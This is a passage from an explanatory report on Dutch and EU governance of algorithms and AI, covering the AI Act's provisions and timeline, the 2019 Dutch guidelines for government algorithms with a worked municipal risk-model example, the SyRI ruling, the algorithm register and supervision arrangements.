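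Buitenweg, who had worked at the institute, replied that people often do not know that an algorithm has disadvantaged them and therefore cannot complain. She asked who would look "under the bonnet" if nobody complained. Keijzer called this an extremely interesting discussion, but turned to facial recognition in glasses without answering the question. Buitenweg had identified a weakness in relying on existing law, because a rejected job applicant rarely sees how a system treated other applicants.

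### From voluntary ethics to the AI Act

By then the Commission had already reported, in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, that more than 350 organisations had tested the list in the pilot and sent comments. Existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This gap weakened the case for relying on existing law and voluntary codes. In July 2020 the expert group published the final list, known as ALTAI, which was still voluntary and also came as an online tool.

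In November 2021 the WRR published *Opgave AI* ("Mission AI"), the study of AI and public values that the Action Plan had announced and Ollongren had expected in 2020. The council compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the computer, "system technologies" that change the whole of society in ways nobody can predict. It therefore wanted lasting government involvement and set five tasks: correcting unrealistic ideas about AI, creating the conditions for it to work, involving society, regulating it and deciding on the country's international position.

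The Dutch cabinet replied eleven months later in the *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022). It agreed that AI was a system technology and now considered an "emphatic role" for government necessary. Most new national measures, including a compulsory algorithm register, were for public bodies. For companies, it still looked mainly to Europe, where the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The cabinet wanted clear rules for responsible use as well as room for businesses to innovate.

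The AI Act turns much of the EU Guidelines into law for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is accurate and secure. Recital 27, part of the Act's introduction, lists all seven of the Guidelines' requirements, but as non-binding principles and a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, so the requirement on environmental well-being remains largely voluntary.

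The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required data sets to be "free of errors and complete". The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible", which is close to the cabinet's position of May 2019. The Act also introduces the CE mark that Moorlag had asked about, although for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider itself checks that the system complies.

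The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are the basis of today's chatbots. Neither the 2019 letters, which were written for single-task systems, nor the Commission's original proposal contained comparable rules. Providers must document their models, including known or estimated energy use, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exemptions for some open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group.

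The rules apply in stages. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which leaves these main dates:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on certain uses, such as social scoring.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for providers of new general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
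- **2 December 2027:** rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027.

The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because technical standards were not ready, a problem Ollongren pointed to in 2019. The high-risk rules will start to apply to recruitment algorithms, which she used as an example of bias, more than eight years after her letter.

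## What safeguards and oversight did the package plan for government algorithms, and what came of them?

The cabinet was willing to regulate its own algorithms more closely than those of companies, first through guidelines and later by law.

### Why existing law fell short

Writing as Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, Dekker saw gaps in data protection law, administrative law and the law on open government. His clearest example was the duty to inform people under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A public body has to inform only the people whose data it processes, so other citizens cannot invoke this duty. It also has to explain the logic behind profiling, but only if a computer takes the decision. This extra duty does not apply when a model picks out a benefit claimant and an official decides what happens next.

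Dekker wanted to start with guidelines because the technology was changing quickly and guidelines are easier to adjust than laws. The cabinet would evaluate them shortly after the summer of 2020. Safeguards that had proved clear and workable could then go into legislation, which supervisors can enforce.

The legislation would cover profiling and some area-based analysis. Profiling assigns characteristics to a person based on what similar people have done, so someone can be judged by a group's bad record. Area-based analysis includes, for instance, forecasting where crime is likely in a certain period. Such a forecast does not assess individuals, but biased data can make it flag the same neighbourhoods too often. Dekker included area-based analysis only where it used personal data and carried risks similar to those of profiling.

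### The guidelines of 2019

Officials from the Tax Administration, the police, Statistics Netherlands and other agencies helped draft the cabinet's *Richtlijnen voor het toepassen van algoritmes door overheden* (the Dutch guidelines), with input from two universities. The seven guidelines cover awareness of risks, explainability, the choice of training data, auditability, accountability, validation and verifiability. Separate advice deals with informing the public.

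A consultative body for digital government would have preferred to call the document an "aid", but the cabinet thought that sounded too optional. The guidelines were still not binding. Public bodies would preferably "comply or explain", meaning follow a guideline or give reasons for departing from it.

The guidelines distinguished explainability from technical transparency. Most citizens learn little from published source code, though it may help experts, and even experts may not understand the result of a very complex model. The guidelines therefore put more weight on a plain explanation of an algorithm's purpose, its data and the factors that decided the outcome.

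### One municipal model, step by step

A municipality might buy a model that compares benefit claims with past cases and gives each one a risk score. Staff would then investigate the claims with the highest scores and decide what to do. Although such risk models look like a clear case of profiling, the cabinet discussed them separately in an annex to the guidelines and promised only to examine whether they also needed safeguards. It was therefore uncertain from the start whether the planned law would cover one of the most obvious uses of algorithms in government.

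The municipality should state on its website that it analyses claims, why it does so and on what legal basis. It should also name the sources of the data, the possible consequences for claimants and the department responsible. Dekker wanted to make publishing such information a legal duty for all profiling, including cases where an official makes the decision.

**Explainability.** If a claimant asks why the municipality selected her, staff should be able to answer in plain language, for example that two recent changes of address and a missing income statement weighed most heavily. Dekker adopted a principle from French law that public bodies should not use algorithms too complex to explain. The guidelines apply it only "in principle" and also hold public bodies accountable for algorithms that nobody can explain in detail, so the drafters apparently expected exceptions. In April 2020 the Kabinet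 (2020) narrowed the principle further, saying that decision rules generally needed more explanation only if they went beyond a direct translation of legislation.

If claimants knew that the model flagged income changes above €300, some might report €290 to avoid being flagged. Under the guidelines, the municipality could publish the variables and keep the thresholds secret. It should then compensate for this secrecy with enough internal and external oversight, and could consider telling the affected person more afterwards. Dekker wanted legislation to define and justify such exceptions. But the public interests he listed included social security, tax and inspection, which gives a benefits department broad grounds to argue for secrecy.

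Validation tests whether a model does what it should, while an audit periodically checks its accuracy. In an invented example, a municipality's staff check 400 claims flagged by a model and find errors in 60, or 15%. In a random sample of 400, they find errors in 48, or 12%. Checking the flagged claims reveals only 12 more errors than checking the random sample, and it means investigating 340 people whose claims were correct. The municipality would have to ask whether that gain justifies the intrusion.

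The municipality should also test for discrimination, but according to a footnote in the guidelines, the law did not yet allow checks that used special categories of data such as ethnicity. Because the municipality bought the model, its contract should give it enough access to test the software. It remains responsible for the results whatever the supplier has agreed to.

For **verifiability**, the municipality should keep the model, data and settings it used, so that a supervisor or court can reproduce the score. The guidelines build on a 2017 ruling by the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, in a case about software for nitrogen permits. The court required the government to disclose its choices, data and assumptions so that people could challenge them.

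The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. When such a decision is based on consent or a contract, the person has a right to human intervention. When it is based on a law, the GDPR requires suitable safeguards but does not explicitly mention human intervention, so Dekker proposed adding that right for decisions based on profiling. The person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the available data.

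Our municipality would fall outside this proposal because its staff take the decisions. The proposal would apply if the model suspended payments automatically, but Dekker noted that no Dutch law yet allowed such decisions outside police work. The guidelines rest on the optimistic assumption that predictive models always leave a person to act on the result, though a busy official may simply follow the score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

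Dekker suggested a ban on using algorithms that change themselves without human control to make fully automated individual decisions based on profiling. The French Constitutional Council had set a similar limit in 2018. Without such a limit, a model's rules could change between two claims without anyone approving the change, and claimants with identical circumstances could get different outcomes. The ban would not have affected the municipality's model as long as staff made the decisions.

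On weapons, Ollongren's human rights letter called for meaningful human control.

The table separates what public bodies could already apply from what Dekker only proposed.

| Safeguard | In the 2019 guidelines | Proposed for legislation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public information | Advice on what to publish | General duty for profiling and area-based analysis |
| Explainability | Yes | Possible legal duty |
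| Secrecy to prevent gaming | Thresholds may stay secret | Exceptions defined and justified by law |
| Validation and audit | Routine tests and records that allow an audit | Possible legal duty |
| Verifiability | Yes | Possible legal duty |
| Human intervention | Reference to the existing GDPR right | Explicit right where a law permits automated decisions based on profiling |
| Limit on self-adjusting algorithms | Not one of the seven guidelines | Ban in fully automated decisions based on profiling |
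| Use of sensitive data against bias | Not yet lawful | New exception |

### Supervision without a new supervisor

The cabinet planned to rely on existing supervisors rather than create a new authority. The Dutch Data Protection Authority would supervise algorithms that use personal data, and sector supervisors would continue to oversee their own fields. The Action Plan gave the example of the health inspectorate, which supervises AI used as a medical device. The Inspection Council, in which the national inspectorates work together, was to get supervisors to share expertise and agree on who did what.

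A parliamentary motion by Kees Verhoeven and Harry van der Molen in May 2019 led to a study of the supervision of government algorithms, and in September the house also asked for a duty to report "intrusive" algorithms. The consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners carried out the study in eight weeks. The resulting report, *Onderzoek Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen door de overheid* (Frissen, van Eck and Drouen, 2019), found no legal gaps. Supervisors could investigate algorithms as part of any government task, even when a supplier wanted to protect its intellectual property.

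They made little use of these powers. None of the bodies in the study regularly investigated government algorithms, and most had only explored the subject. The central government's internal auditor was ahead of the rest and developing a method for examining algorithms. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the National Ombudsman lacked the staff and facilities to analyse systems themselves, and the justice inspectorate said it would need more money.

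Frissen and colleagues advised against a separate supervisor for now, but wanted a review after two years. They recommended a legal duty of care, regular external audits and an impact assessment before any public body used an algorithm, whether or not it processed personal data. They pointed out that officials interpret a law when they turn it into code. Parliament does not see those choices, even though the software applies them to every case.

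The researchers rejected the duty to report. "Intrusive" was hard to define, and it was unclear whether it would include the software that helps decide when to close a storm surge barrier. A register could also create false certainty. Under the old data protection law, organisations had to report their data processing, and many people took an entry in the register as proof that the processing was legal, although nobody had checked.

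The warning is sensible, but much of the study's evidence came from interviews with supervisors about their own work. The researchers also concentrated on central government and had less to say about municipalities, which decide on many benefits.

In its April 2020 response, *Reactie op het onderzoek ‘Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen’*, the cabinet agreed that a separate supervisor was unnecessary for now and added that one would compete with the Data Protection Authority. It chose an impact assessment over a duty to report, and planned to talk with supervisors about regular investigations, with an emphasis on self-learning algorithms that predict behaviour.

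They also accepted that there were no legal gaps, but acknowledged that an algorithm might have no supervisor to check that it complied with the law if it used no personal data and fell outside every sector supervisor's field. Government auditors could still examine such an algorithm, but the lack of a supervisor seems to be a gap.

### The SyRI judgment

By then a court had already examined the government's approach to secrecy in a case about SyRI, a system for detecting fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI combined personal data from many public bodies and flagged people who might deserve investigation. Authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers had sued the state.

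On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim. But it held that a state using new technology has a special responsibility to balance the benefits against the intrusion on private life, and that the legislation did not strike a fair balance.

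Transparency was the main problem. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people who knew them could adapt their behaviour. The law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. People could not check why the system had flagged them, and the court could not verify how the model worked or whether the government had adequately addressed the risk of discrimination. The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

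The state did not appeal. The judgment did not forbid risk models or data matching in general, but it weakened the case for leaving safeguards to voluntary guidelines. The court treated transparency and verifiability as conditions that the legislation itself had to meet, while Dekker had planned to decide later which safeguards to make compulsory.

### What the cabinet did not know

Members of parliament then asked for a list of all intrusive analyses by central government, "such as SyRI". Dekker and Knops replied in May 2020 that there was no such list (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2020). They referred to a 2018 survey by Statistics Netherlands and to a Netherlands Court of Audit investigation that was still under way. They also did not know how often outside suppliers were involved.

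In their other answers, the ministers made each public body responsible for arranging its own validation and audits and for deciding how to show that a method was scientifically sound. They refused to set one acceptable error rate, which was reasonable. As they pointed out, traffic data need not be as accurate for planning road maintenance as for estimating how quickly an ambulance will arrive.

They could not give a date for legislation either. New rules might go into the Dutch GDPR implementation act, the General Administrative Law Act or a separate act. The cabinet first wanted to evaluate the guidelines and see what the European Commission would propose.

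### From revised guidelines to the register

Dekker had intended to test the guidelines on real cases in the transparency lab. In April 2020 the Kabinet reported a test by the research organisation Waag, which used cases from government agencies. Waag found the guidelines useful for developing algorithms and for discussing the right questions. Wide use would require more support, a place in normal working procedures and more precise wording in some parts. The association of municipalities, VNG, separately analysed whether its members could carry out the guidelines and what that would cost.

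The cabinet used this work to revise the guidelines, which remained non-binding. It published the revised version in March 2021, several months later than first planned. In its progress letter of June 2021, the cabinet combined its separate projects into one policy agenda on standards and supervision for algorithms.

Rotterdam's audit office found that the city paid some attention to ethical principles in its use of algorithms, but not across the whole organisation, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021). In 2022 the Court of Audit examined nine algorithms in central government and the police, and only three met all its basic requirements. One of the six that failed was the police system for predicting where crime would occur, the kind of area-based analysis for which Dekker had proposed legal safeguards.

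The general law he had in mind had still not appeared when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. That year, the government was still asking, in a public consultation on changes to the General Administrative Law Act, how the law should deal with algorithmic decisions. Waiting for EU rules avoided conflicts with them, but it also left simpler risk models without the planned safeguards, because a basic scoring formula may not count as AI under the AI Act.

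The cabinet later changed its mind about a public list and, in December 2022, opened a national register where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. It planned to make registration compulsory. In October 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only 5% of them in the register. Many of the others were experiments or had little effect on citizens, so the figure does not mean that 95% were wrongly left out. But citizens could not rely on the register to find out whether an agency used AI. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, public bodies will also have to register in an EU database most of the high-risk systems they use.

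### The Data Protection Authority and the AI Act

The cabinet also changed its position on supervision. The coalition agreement of December 2021 promised an algorithm supervisor, and in January 2023 the Data Protection Authority started a new department to coordinate existing supervisors. The department identifies risks across sectors, reports on them regularly and helps supervisors interpret rules consistently. This was a compromise between parliament, which wanted a watchdog, and the cabinet, which objected to a separate body. The new role gave the authority no power over other supervisors.

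The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties now said that the task went beyond government algorithms and that every supervisor, from market authorities to national inspectorates, would have to be able to deal with the effects of AI in its own field.

The same idea shaped the plans for supervising the AI Act. In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure advised the cabinet to divide the work as follows:

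- **Data Protection Authority:** most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as recruitment and decisions on public benefits.
- **Financial supervisors AFM and DNB:** high-risk AI in the financial sector.
- **Authority for Digital Infrastructure and the transport inspectorate:** AI in critical infrastructure.
- **Existing product supervisors:** AI in products they already oversee, such as medical devices and toys.

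The Data Protection Authority and the Authority for Digital Infrastructure would coordinate supervision. Member states had to designate their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but the Netherlands missed that deadline.
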